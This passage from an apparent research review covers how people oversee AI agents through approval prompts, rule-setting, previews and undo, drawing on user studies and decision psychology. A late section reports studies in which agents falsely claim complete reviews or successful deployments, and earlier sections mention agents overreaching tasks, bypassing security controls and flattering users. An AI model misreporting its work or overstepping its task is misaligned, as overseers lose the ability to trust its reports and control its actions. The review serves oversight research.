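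*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026), a study based on 163,487 Reddit posts, includes a complaint that shows how this can happen. A user spent a long time reviewing a plan because the agent kept proposing unnecessary components, including a new email service when the project already had one. The plan included more than the user wanted but nothing dangerous, and it is easier to object to extra components before the agent starts building. Anthropic doesn't report why users reject plans, so we don't know how many rejections are of this kind.

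Experience may still contribute, because users soon learn that reading plans is worthwhile. At a rejection rate of 39%, someone who reads five plans has a 92% chance of finding at least one they want to change. For five permission prompts, the chance is 14%. Roth, Wänke and Erev, in *Click or skip*, found in laboratory experiments that decisions about whether to check something resemble other decisions from experience. They note that many consumers skip terms and conditions even when a quick look could save them money, yet check their phones while driving. If users treat approval requests the same way, they will read the kinds that usually need changing, even if approving a prompt they skip could do far more damage.

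### People who have lived through a failure

Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 people who regularly use agents. Participants read a scenario of about 150 words for each of five kinds of failure, such as an agent bypassing a security control or reporting work it hadn't done. They said whether they had experienced each kind of failure, thought it plausible, or thought it implausible, and then rated it on three five-point scales.

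This produced 365 ratings, 187 of them from people who had experienced the failure, 114 from people who found it plausible and 64 from people who found it implausible. The table shows how the ratings of people who had not experienced the failure differed from those of people who had.

| Rating, from 1 to 5 | Plausible but never experienced | Implausible |
|---|---|---|
| How serious the failure is | 0.60 higher | 0.84 higher |
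| How easy it is to notice | 0.48 lower | 0.34 lower |
| Willingness to delegate again | 0.87 lower | 0.98 lower |

All of these differences are statistically significant except the 0.34 (p = 0.062). They account for some people giving higher ratings than others and some kinds of failure being worse than others.

Mittal and colleagues link the pattern to the description-experience gap, but the link is fairly loose. Survey respondents judged how bad a failure is once it has happened, not how much its probability should count. Someone who has experienced a failure may simply know better how much work it takes to fix. Willingness to delegate is closer to a choice, but the choice was hypothetical.

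The survey also provides little evidence about rare disasters. Only one of the 14 people who rated leaks of private information had experienced one, while 15 of the 17 who rated excessive agreement with the user had experienced it.

Mittal and colleagues deliberately recruited frequent users for their survey, so people who had given up on agents after a bad experience couldn't take part. Suppose 100 people experience the same failure, and half rate its seriousness 2 and the other half 4, for an average of 3. If half of the people who rated it 4 stop using agents, the average among the remaining users is 2.67. That drop of 0.33 would explain more than half of the 0.60 difference, even though nobody had changed their mind. People who mind failures less may also delegate more, and so run into more failures. To test these explanations, researchers would have to follow users over time and include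 those who quit.

People who think a failure is less serious don't necessarily check the agent's work less. One participant's agent had gone beyond its task, so they threw away all its changes and redid the fix by hand. They called this only slightly serious and were somewhat likely to delegate again, but they now routinely reviewed changes instead of trusting the agent's summary. People who had experienced a failure were more likely to suggest checking by hand or rewording instructions, while people who had only imagined one were more likely to suggest restricting the agent's permissions. This supports the prediction that a bad outcome makes people more careful, at least for a while, though the survey didn't measure how long the effect lasts.

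People also had trouble remembering failures without help. Only 36 of the 73 described a specific case when first asked. Nobody mentioned excessive flattery, although 13 of the 16 people who later read about it said they had experienced it. An overseer who relies on whatever comes to mind may therefore use a small and unrepresentative part of their experience.

### Blanket approval

Many people avoid approval prompts. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 reports of file damage and related flaws, and in 105 of them the way users reviewed actions contributed to the problem. In 80 of those 105, the agent's actions were approved automatically. In 31, the prompt contained too little information for the user to judge the action, and a few reports involved both problems. One user of the coding agent Cursor turned off its delete protection so that it could remove duplicate files, and Cursor later deleted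 90% of the project.

We can't tell from these reports how much blanket approval adds to the risk, because they leave out all the sessions where it did no harm. But it is common. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users have at some point either switched them off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Among command-line users, 5% allow every shell command, and another 43% have written rules that let the agent run any script in a language such as Python, which in practice permits almost anything.

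Underweighting could explain why people choose these settings, since turning off the prompts saves time in nearly every session. But some of these users may have good backups or work in an isolated environment, which could make their choice sensible.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, practitioners gave other reasons. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee used to worry about permissions, but the requests were all similar, "so after that, I stopped caring". Another reads nothing when only three hours are left to deliver something. A third interviewee had become more careful after reading horror stories about agents, which is consistent with vivid descriptions making people weigh a risk more heavily.

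These are people's own accounts of their behaviour, and they are probably flattering. The study also warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, tiredness or hurry. A system that learns a user's preferences from past clicks could therefore infer that the user wants to allow something they never really considered.

### Fatigue, habituation and trust

Fatigue would make people less careful as they answer more prompts, whatever happens after they approve them. One interviewee who reads every request called doing so exhausting, and the drop from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's study fits this explanation well. But fatigue can hardly explain why most testers approved the dangerous command early on.

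Yan's results also suggest that reducing the number of prompts may not be enough. Another group in that study set their own rules beforehand and then answered 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18. They approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 40.3% among people who judged every action. The rules people chose determined which prompts they saw, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of fatigue, and 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone.

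Habituation is a weakening response to something a person has seen many times. It differs from fatigue because it depends on how familiar a warning is, so even a well-rested person may ignore one they see often. *Let the Agent Do It?* cites earlier research that found habituation to browser warnings and security dialogs. Habituation could explain why the interviewee stopped caring once the requests looked alike, and why 63.6% of respondents said they look more closely at unexpected ones. In Anthropic's study, the planted command appeared in an ordinary permission prompt, which habituated testers might well have approved without reading. The content of the prompt matters too, and *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* tested four versions of an approval screen on 80 reviewers.

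People may also overestimate the agent's reliability, a mistaken belief that underlies automation bias and complacency. Underweighting, by contrast, can happen even when people know the true odds. Asking people how likely they think harm is would help tell the two apart, but Anthropic reports no such estimates from its testers.

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) gave 240 people a simulated AI system that checked grammar, planned trips and answered questions about images, with a different accuracy on each task. Whether people accepted its answers depended mainly on how accurate they believed it was. As they saw results, they adjusted this belief in the right direction, but only about half as much as the evidence warranted.

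This suggests a short run of safe approvals shouldn't produce much over-trust by itself. But people carried their beliefs from one task to the next. When someone's estimate of the system's accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task, their estimate at the start of the next was 3 to 4 points higher. A user who has watched an agent edit text well for weeks may therefore trust it too much the first time it asks to delete something.

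People can continue to over-trust an automated system after it fails seriously. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, cite a study in which people kept relying on an automated engine monitor after a simulated catastrophe. That conflicts with the prediction that a loss makes overseers cautious. In their own experiment with 364 people, the effect of a single error on trust depended on its severity and timing. But the errors were false alarms, and people may react differently when a system misses a real danger.

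### Rare targets in visual search

In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed that rarity itself makes people more likely to miss a target, which is called the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts that people missed 7% of targets when half of the searches contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, the effect also occurs in trained radiologists and airport screeners, and is hard to reduce.

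People might miss rare targets because they become worse at telling them apart from everything else, or because they want more evidence before they report one. Signal detection theory separates these possibilities. If H is the share of targets a person reports and F is the share of harmless items they wrongly report, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. The first measure, d′, is sensitivity, or how well the person can tell targets from harmless items. The second, c, is the criterion, which is higher when the person needs more evidence to report a target.

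For example, suppose someone reports 93% of targets and wrongly reports 7% of harmless items. Their sensitivity is 2.95 and their criterion is 0. If they become more reluctant to report anything, and their criterion rises to 0.95 while their ability to tell the items apart stays the same, they will report only 70% of targets and 0.8% of harmless items.

When targets become rare, people mostly become less willing to report them. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that the criterion rose by about 1.8 standard deviations, with no reliable change in sensitivity. Smaller studies tended to find larger shifts, so the true average may be lower.

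By the same calculation, Yan's participants, who blocked 59.6% of overreaching actions and 5.9% of required ones, had a sensitivity of about 1.8. Anthropic's testers caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands, but their sensitivity can't be calculated because Anthropic doesn't report how often they refused harmless ones. If they refused just one harmless command in about 540, their sensitivity would also be about 1.8, which would mean they could recognise danger but were very reluctant to refuse. If they refused 3% of harmless commands, roughly the rate at which ordinary users refuse prompts, their sensitivity would be only about 0.8, and the bigger problem would be that they couldn't tell which commands were dangerous.

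Rarity alone probably doesn't explain the testers' result. People in Wolfe's experiment still found 70% of targets when only 1% of searches contained one. But they knew what they were looking for, while the testers weren't told to look for dangerous commands.

A higher criterion can also be reasonable when targets are rare, because an ambiguous item is then less likely to be a target, but this depends on how bad a miss is compared with a needless check. In the shared-folder example, one deletion in 200 does harm, and a check is worthwhile if the chance of harm is above 1 in 600. The user should therefore check unless the command looks at least three times as typical of harmless requests as of harmful ones. If a needless check were as bad as a missed harm, checking would be worthwhile only if the command looked 199 times as typical of harmful requests as of harmless ones. Overseers make a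 mistake if they raise their criterion because harm is rare without considering how much work they could lose.

People searching for targets respond to the stakes, but not enough to cancel the effect of rarity. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, a larger reward for rare targets helped people find them, but frequency had more influence than reward when the two favoured different targets.

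The low-prevalence effect seems to depend heavily on whether people learn if they were right. Caruso and colleagues found that the criterion shifted by about one standard deviation more in studies that gave feedback after every search than in studies that gave none. In studies they cite on spotting road hazards and identifying cancer cells, the effect appeared only with feedback. *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) discusses an experiment on sorting simple items that found the opposite effect: people called more of the ambiguous items targets when targets were rare. Caruso and colleagues report that this reversal occurs when people get no feedback.

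An overseer usually doesn't find out whether an approved command was safe, so the low-prevalence effect might be weaker for approval requests than for most laboratory searches, or even reversed. But Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on. Perhaps they saw no trouble after approving commands and took this as a sign that they had been right. Fatigue and habituation can explain the drop without this assumption.

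Feedback does little to distinguish the low-prevalence effect from underweighting, since it also leads people to give less weight to rare losses in gambles. The two may partly be the same process. But according to *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue*, just telling people that targets will be rare can produce the low-prevalence effect. The usual account of the gap predicts the opposite. A message that an agent's commands are safe 999 times in 1,000 could therefore make some users more worried about harm and others less careful in checking for it.

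Inattention could also be the main cause. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, compared searches by 60 people in which a target was present 10% or 50% of the time, and concluded that people miss rare targets mostly because their minds wander. If people sometimes report "no target" without really looking, they will find fewer targets and raise fewer false alarms, which can look partly like a higher criterion in the averages. For approvals, this would make the low-prevalence effect harder to separate from fatigue.

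### An experiment to separate the explanations

The data so far don't isolate underweighting, because no study has varied what overseers learn about outcomes while keeping everything else the same. An experiment could do this with the shared-folder example. *The impact of experience on the tendency to accept recommended defaults* (Roth, Waldman and Erev, 2024) used 100 trials per person to study how experience affects whether people accept recommendations. A similar format would work here.

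Each participant would answer 200 deletion requests and could give up two points to check any of them before approving it. For half of the participants, one request in 200 would cause a loss of 1,200 points, and for the other half, one in ten would cause a loss of 60. The expected loss per request would be six points in both groups, so checking would be equally worthwhile. All the requests would have the same wording, so participants could not search it for clues, and everyone would know the odds from the start. Within each half, some people would see the result of every approval and others would see results only at the end.

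If people underweight rare events they have experienced, those who see results should check less often when the loss is rare and large than when it is common and small. The difference should be smaller or absent among people who don't see results. Fatigue and habituation alone would reduce checking about equally in all four groups. The researchers would also ask participants from time to time how likely they thought harm was. If checking fell only among people whose estimates also fell, over-trust would be the better explanation.

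Two additions could distinguish fatigue from habituation. Some participants would take a break after 100 requests, and others would continue without a break but see a prompt that looked different. Tired people should recover after the break, and habituated ones should pay more attention to the new prompt.

Studying the low-prevalence effect would require a second experiment, since the first gives people nothing to search for. It could plant dangerous commands among ordinary ones, vary how common they are, and randomise when each one appears. With one planted command per person, about 105 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a drop as large as the one from 17% to 5%. The researchers would also need to record refusals of harmless commands. If Anthropic's vendor kept those records for its 1,053 testers, the company could already check whether the testers became worse at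 recognising danger during a session or just less willing to refuse.

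## How the content and layout of an approval request change decisions

People seem to approve fewer unsafe actions when an approval request gives them the relevant facts. There is less evidence that arranging the same facts more clearly helps, and a clearer layout can make people more confident in a wrong answer. No study of agent approvals seems to have tested whether stating the odds of harm helps, so the evidence on that comes mostly from medicine.

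### Rewriting the deletion prompt

In the shared-folder example, the user sees only the deletion command. A designer could add facts about the files it would delete, combine the facts into a statement of what will happen, or add an estimate of how often such clean-ups go wrong. The table gives an example of each, with invented figures.

| Version | Text below the command |
|---|---|
| More facts | Your request: "Clear out the old files." Files selected: 1,312 (40 GB). Opened in the past month: 46. Goes to recycle bin: no. Backup: none. |
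| A consequence | This will permanently delete 46 files that your team opened in the past month, including a scanned contract. You have no backup. |
| A stated risk | Out of 1,000 clean-ups like this one, 5 destroy something the team needs. |

Someone who reads the list of facts can work out the consequence only if they notice the 46 files and connect them with the missing backup. With the consequence version, they don't have to make that connection. The risk version contains no information about these particular files, and it is the only version with a probability, so it is the closest to the descriptions in laboratory gambles.

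Prompts in existing systems differ in similar ways. Wang and colleagues classify them by whether they show only the raw action or add its risk or context. Whether the user can undo the action is worth including, because it is hard to guess. Among file-damage reports where it was clear whether the user could recover, Zhong and colleagues found that 31% of users could recover easily, 29% needed a lot of effort, and the rest could recover only partly or not at all.

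### Four screens for the same requests

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* tested how adding facts to an approval request and organising them affected people's decisions. Eighty unpaid volunteers each judged 12 requests from an agent, half of which broke a restriction the user had set at the start. In one case, the user had asked the agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only summary totals to an outside auditor. The agent later asked to send the auditor report.csv. The auditor was an approved recipient and the file name looked ordinary, but the agent had built the file from raw invoice rows.

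Twenty people used each of four screens. The simplest gave a short description of the action, and the second added exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third also showed the user's original restriction and a chronological log of the agent's earlier steps. The fourth contained the same facts as the log, but a statement above the buttons connected the relevant steps. In the invoice case, the statement said that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the agent would send it to the auditor. People still had to decide whether this broke the restriction.

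| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension score | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Details, restriction and log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, organised by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

More facts account for 22.5 points of the fall in unsafe approvals, and better organisation accounts for the other 8.3. The effect of organisation is uncertain. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, the researchers estimated a reduction of 7.9 points, with a 95% credible interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The consequence screen may therefore be no safer than the log, although people decided about five seconds faster with it.

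People also approved fewer harmless requests as the screens became fuller. They seem to have become both readier to refuse and better at recognising violations. Signal detection formulas applied to the pooled percentages give a sensitivity, or ability to tell violations from harmless requests, of about 1.3 with the short description and 1.8 with the consequence screen. The criterion falls from about 0.75 to 0.19, so people needed less evidence to refuse.

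When a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with the log and 7 of 30 with the consequence screen. A single statement may be too short to explain such a chain, and the researchers suggest adding a diagram or a step-by-step derivation.

The study was small, and the researchers did not preregister their analysis. Unsafe requests were also far more common in the study than they would be in most real work. Suppose one request in 200 is unsafe, and people refuse unsafe and harmless requests at the rates found in the study. In 10,000 requests, people using the consequence screen would refuse about 15 more unsafe requests than people using the short description, but also about 580 more harmless ones.

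If each unsafe action wastes 20 hours of work, as in the shared-folder example, the consequence screen would save about 308 hours of work and add 47 hours of reading. It would be worth using if a needless refusal wasted less than about 27 minutes on average. That threshold could be quite different in reality, because it is based on a small drop in approvals of harmless requests, from 110 to 103 out of 120. People also tend to report fewer targets when targets are rare, so if unsafe requests are rare, people might refuse fewer requests, both harmless and unsafe.

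### Faster checks and misplaced confidence

Long traces are hard to check, but a tidier version can hide mistakes. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this problem using Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web for its user. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

Participants in one study used the agent's existing display, which lists its steps with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six cases, the agent couldn't find the youth price and made an estimate, which only three people noticed.

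The researchers then made three kinds of summary by hand and asked people to judge finished tasks. People recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each kind of summary came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. An overseer reviewing a plan could make the same mistake, because a sensible list of steps doesn't show whether the agent will carry them out correctly.

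The last study combined the checklist with the full trace and let people click on a requirement to see the evidence for it. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with the original one. Half the answers were wrong. Accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1%, which is only two more correct judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. The two extra correct judgements were about right answers, which nobody rejected with the new display.

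People who caught an error did so faster with the new display, taking 230 seconds on average instead of 271. But when people accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was higher with the new display, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale instead of 3.6. When they accepted a right answer, it was slightly lower, at 4.7 instead of 5.0, so confidence no longer indicated whether they were right. These averages are imprecise because few people took part. Many participants also redid the task in a browser, which may have made the difference between the displays' results smaller than it would be in everyday use.

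The checklist showed a green tick beside each requirement that the agent had reported as complete in its trace, even if the report was false. The researchers suspect that these ticks made people too confident. In the study of the four screens, the statements about consequences were correct, and people's confidence matched their accuracy slightly better with the consequence screen than with the log. A summary may therefore make people's confidence match their accuracy better or worse, depending on whether its contents are true.

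Participants particularly liked the list of assumptions. For the shared folder, it could include "'Old' means unchanged for a year, even if someone has opened the file since." This would show users an interpretation they might never have thought to question.

### Rules written in advance

A user can also make some decisions before any approval request appears. Yan's preregistered study compared three ways of supervising the same 18 actions. One group of 34 people judged every action, and another group of 44 judged only the actions that an automated reviewer passed on to them. A third group of 35 first wrote a rule for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. Each rule told the assistant to go ahead, to ask first, or never to take that kind of action.

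People who wrote rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the overreach than people who judged every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1 points). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with the automated reviewer, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which left those decisions until the assistant asked. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, people approved 133 when the assistant asked, and 15 ran because of an "allow" rule. In 56 cases, someone said before the task that the assistant should never take a particular action, but then wrote an "ask" rule that covered it. They approved the action in 24 of those cases.

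All three groups read the same descriptions, so the wording can't explain the difference. Of the 34 people who judged every action, 12 approved the permanent deletion of an old timesheet, compared with 17 of the 29 rule-writers who received that request. Some of the strictest rule-writers never saw certain requests because they had banned that kind of action. For example, 10 of the 35 rule-writers had banned reading private information. But even if every action blocked by a rule counts as a refusal, 60% of overreaching actions went ahead among rule-writers, compared with 40% among people who judged every action.

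Perhaps the people who wrote rules felt that those rules had already dealt with the danger. Yan didn't ask for their reasons, and they didn't report feeling reliably more in control than the other groups. Yan also recruited extra people for the rule-writing group only, but the result was similar without them.

Yan suggests showing people, before they choose "ask", which actions will trigger prompts. The prompt could also remind users of what they said earlier, much as the fuller screens in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* repeated the original restriction. For the timesheet, it might read, "You said the assistant should never delete files like this."

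### Ways to state a risk

A 0.5% risk of harm is the same as 5 harmful clean-ups out of 1,000. *Beyond Fracture Probability* (2026), a review of how doctors can explain the risk of broken bones, reports that people consistently find natural frequencies, such as "X out of 100 people like you", easier to understand than percentages. Natural frequencies also have the advantage of naming the group the number describes. In a permission prompt, "clean-ups like this one" could mean every deletion by any agent or only this agent's deletions in shared folders, which may have very different risks.

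*Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians* (2023) also recommends stating absolute risks rather than relative ones. A warning that a command doubles the risk of data loss could mean a rise from 1 in 200 to 1 in 100, or from 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 100,000.

Frequencies can mislead people who pay too much attention to the number of harmful cases and too little to the total, an error called denominator neglect. They may find "5 in 1,000" more worrying than "1 in 200", though the risks are equal. A designer can reduce the problem by using the same total throughout. According to *Beyond Fracture Probability*, it also helps to draw the whole group and highlight the affected members. For the deletion, that could be a grid of 200 squares with one coloured in.

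A fact box is a table that compares the benefits and harms of different choices. Hertwig and Wulff show one that compares outcomes for children with a middle-ear infection who took either antibiotics or a placebo. A fact box for the deletion could compare approving the command at once with looking through the files first. This one uses the earlier figures for the shared folder.

| Out of 1,000 clean-ups | Approve at once | Look through the files first |
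|---|---|---|
| Clean-ups that destroy something the team needs | 5 | 0 |
| Time spent replacing lost work | 100 hours | 0 hours |
| Time spent checking | 0 hours | 33 hours |

The table also lists the cost of checking, so a reader can see that checking is worthwhile on average even though it is usually unnecessary.

Trials in medicine give mixed results on whether tables are easier to understand than text. *Effect of different visual presentations on the comprehension of prognostic information* (2021) describes a trial about ear infections in which people answered 85% of questions correctly with a table and 72% with text. Two studies about cancer found no significant difference. Even if tables were clearly easier to understand, that wouldn't show how people use the numbers, because someone can understand "5 out of 1,000" and still worry about it too much or too little. *Risk communication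 in tables versus text* (Brick, McDowell and Freeman, 2020) compared the formats in 2,305 UK residents, but its main measure was comprehension.

A small risk can become a large one over many approvals. If each clean-up has a 1 in 200 risk of harm, the chance of at least one harm is 5% over ten clean-ups, 22% over 50 and 63% over 200. A prompt could therefore read: "If you approve 200 clean-ups like this without checking, you have a 63% chance of losing something the team needs." Hertwig and Wulff mention a similar problem among young smokers, who may see little or no risk in each cigarette because the danger of lung cancer builds up over decades.

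On an ordinary permission prompt, people might mistake the 63% for the risk of the one deletion they are being asked to approve. It would fit better next to a button such as "always allow", where one click approves a long series of actions.

### Needless refusals

Even a true warning can make people refuse useful actions. Naming a possible harm tends to make it seem more likely, and many people are already wary of deletion. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 69.2% of the practitioners who answered questions about permissions were less likely to let an agent delete files than to grant other permissions, and 23.4% would never allow it.

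How much overreacting matters depends on what a worried user does next. In the shared-folder example, a two-minute look through the files is worthwhile even at the stated risk, but a user who refuses the command may spend an hour clearing out the folder by hand. Even if they make no mistakes, that hour is worthwhile only if the chance of harm is above 1 in 20, ten times the stated risk.

When a prompt offers only yes and no, a worried user has no quick way to be careful. A third button, "Show me the files", would let them respond to a frightening warning by spending two minutes checking. People often look for a way to check even when the prompt doesn't offer one.

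People may stop reading a warning that appears on every clean-up request. A warning also tends to have less effect on people who have already taken the risk safely many times. It would be more useful if it appeared mainly on dangerous requests.

Suppose the software adds a warning only when a command would delete recently opened files. Of 1,000 clean-ups, 5 do harm. The warning appears on 4 of those 5 and on 50 of the 995 harmless ones. Harm would then follow 4 of the 54 clean-ups with a warning, or 7%, and only 1 of the 946 without one.

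The expected loss is 89 minutes for a clean-up with the warning and a little over one minute for one without it. A user who does the two-minute check only when the warning appears would spend about two hours checking and lose 20 hours of work to the one harmful clean-up that had no warning. The total is 22 hours, compared with 33 for checking every clean-up and 100 for checking none.

These figures are invented, and a less accurate warning would save less. But they illustrate why a specific fact about the files can be more useful than an average risk, which is the same for every request. An average risk may also be hard to estimate, because users and developers don't hear about every harmful deletion.

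### Agents that summarise their own work

Even a well-designed approval request will mislead people if its contents are false, and the agent often supplies those contents. For example, it might add to the deletion prompt that it checked all 1,312 files and found none in use.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested how far people can trust such claims. They asked agents based on 12 models to review sets of files, such as the code of a billing service, and compared the agents' reports with records of which files they had opened. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread. A file counted as opened if the agent had read even one line that appeared nowhere else. The researchers made sure that all the files would fit in each model's working memory.

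When their reviews were incomplete, agents claimed in 52.8% of reports that the review was complete, and in another 27.5% they didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed the researchers' planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

Agents also make false claims in ordinary work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of 435 reports from real sessions. Of 339 claims that agents withdrew or corrected after a user challenged them, 69% overstated what the agent had achieved.

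Some of the claims relied on real evidence that was about something other than what the agent claimed. In one case, an agent reported that a new version of a service was "deployed and healthy", but the successful result was for an older version. An agent could make a similar mistake with the shared folder by reporting a successful backup that was made before the contract arrived.

A second model can catch many of these errors. Asked only to find false claims in a report, GPT-6 Astra caught 60% of them. With a guide to common types of error, it caught 87%, and 91% of the claims it flagged were in fact false. An overseer who relied on this check would still miss about one false claim in eight.

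Another solution is to take the facts from a source that the agent doesn't control. The consequence screen in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* uses a separate program that records the agent's actions and tracks which files the agent used to make others. The screen links each statement to the recorded steps and is meant to show when evidence is missing. For the deletion, the operating system could supply the number of files and when people last opened them.

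The separate program can also be wrong. In a test without participants, it correctly flagged 107 of 120 violations. A user who sees a clear statement of the consequences may have little reason to suspect that something is missing. The researchers warn that a confidently worded but incorrect summary could make people trust the system too much. They propose a study that would show people deliberately wrong or incomplete summaries and measure how many they catch.

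## Showing overseers outcomes without the harm

An approval request can be inaccurate if its source is, so a designer may prefer to let users see what an action does. The software can run the action on a copy first, or run it for real and keep a way to undo it. Designers can also have users practise on simulated or past accidents, or occasionally insert a fake dangerous command among the real approval requests. Most of the evidence on these methods comes from investment experiments and airport security, because researchers have hardly tested them on people who supervise agents.

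| Method | In the shared folder | What the user learns |
|---|---|---|
| Dry run | The software lists the files the command would delete | What this command would do |
| Undo | Deleted files stay in a recycle bin for 30 days | What this command did, including some harm that takes days to appear |
| Practice | The user judges made-up clean-ups and sees how each one ends | How often clean-ups go wrong, or what a bad one looks like |
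| Planted test | A fake dangerous command sometimes replaces a real one, and the user finds out at once whether they caught it | Whether they are still paying attention |

### Running the command on a copy

Replacing `-delete` with `-print` turns the deletion command into a dry run that lists the files without deleting them. The user can then look through the list, which is the two-minute check in the earlier example.

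Many commands have no such option. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes CAPER, which works for any shell command an agent proposes. CAPER saves a snapshot of the container (the sealed-off environment the agent works in), runs the command there, and reports its effects to an approver while withholding the output from the agent. If the approver allows the command, the container stays as it is and the agent gets the output. If not, CAPER restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason for the refusal so that it can plan something else. This could help with a command such as `python3 setup.py`, because an approver can tell almost nothing about what it will do from its text.

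A dry run makes the description-experience gap matter less, because the user can look for signs that this particular command is harmful instead of having to weigh a 1-in-200 chance of harm.

In *From Control to Foresight*, He and Lim (2026) propose showing users several possible futures before they commit to one. In their example, an agent wants to book a flight with a one-hour layover. The user sees that this route has a 30% risk of delay, that a later flight would avoid the risk for $50 more, and that they could also fly to a different airport. He and Lim haven't tested the idea on users, and they warn that a language model asked to imagine the future may invent things, leave out important dependencies or be too optimistic.

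Running the action avoids that problem. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) describes a safeguard that tries the action in a separate copy and uses the result instead of a model's prediction. For example, if an agent is about to publish a document without removing confidential details, the trial reveals the disclosure, and the safeguard then tests any revised draft. But the safeguard detects only the kinds of harm its safety checks cover.

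Some consequences happen outside any copy. Restoring a snapshot can't unsend an email, so CAPER blocks network access during the trial and reports each attempted connection, with its destination and the files the program had read beforehand. The user can stop a transfer before any data leaves, but can't see what the recipient would have done with it. The user also can't tell from a copy of the shared folder that a colleague will need the scanned contract in spring.

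Previews take time too, so users may want them only for some actions. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose agent, nearly everyone was dissatisfied with a task in which the agent sent an email without showing it first. Yet participants who wanted to confirm the email first didn't want to be interrupted while the agent searched their files. Long tasks are harder to preview because later steps may depend on the results of earlier ones.

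### Keeping a way back

If the agent moves the old files to a recycle bin, the user can approve first and find out later whether anyone misses them. Suppose restoring a file takes five minutes, and the team notices 80% of harmful deletions before the bin empties. The average harmful deletion then costs

0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1,200 = 244 minutes

At one harmful deletion in 200, the expected loss per clean-up falls from 6 minutes to 1.2, so the two-minute check is no longer worthwhile. The check becomes worthwhile again if the team notices fewer than about two-thirds of the losses in time.

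An undo period also lets an overcautious user learn, at little risk, that most deletions are harmless, which could counter the hot-stove effect. But it depends on someone looking for the file within 30 days. The user also wanted the clean-up because the folder was nearly full, and a recycle bin on the same drive wouldn't free any space.

### Practising with simulated investments

Everyday experience can mislead an overseer who never hears about most of the harm. Hogarth and Soyer (2011), in *Sequentially Simulated Outcomes*, call such experience "wicked" and experience that represents the risk accurately "kind." In two experiments, they let people watch simulated outcomes one at a time, and even people with little knowledge of statistics made accurate inferences. Hogarth and Soyer (2015) suggested that forecasters should give decision makers a simulation to try, because people may not understand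 what a forecast implies when it is given as a set of probabilities.

Researchers have tried this most thoroughly with investments. In 2013, Kaufmann, Weber and Haisley published an online experiment in which people could draw sample returns from a risky fund before deciding how much to put into it. They drew 14.5 times on average, and then a computer displayed eight more draws and filled in the rest of the distribution at increasing speed. People who used this tool invested more in the risky fund than others.

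With so few draws, some participants may have missed the bad years. Bradbury, Hens and Zeisberger (2015), in *Improving Investment Decisions with Simulated Experience*, therefore made everyone draw 130 times. In their main experiment, 105 students in Zurich invested about $25 in one of five products. The safest paid a guaranteed 3.6%, and the riskiest followed a stock index with an average yearly return of 8.2%. The students chose once after reading about the returns and again after the draws, and one of the two choices counted for real money.

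After the draws, 35.2% of the students switched to a riskier product and 16.2% to a safer one. In a later version, 80 other students first saw a detailed bar chart of the returns, and 37.5% still switched to a riskier product and 11.3% to a safer one. The students had enough draws to see large losses. Three out of four saw the index fall by more than 20% between 8 and 16 times, close to the expected 12.

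The researchers also asked students in the main experiment to estimate the odds before any draws and again after their first 30. The table shows the median estimates.

| Result for the index over a year | True probability | Estimate after reading | Estimate after 30 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any loss | 23.3% | 35% | 25% |
| Loss of more than 10% | 16.7% | 20% | 15% |
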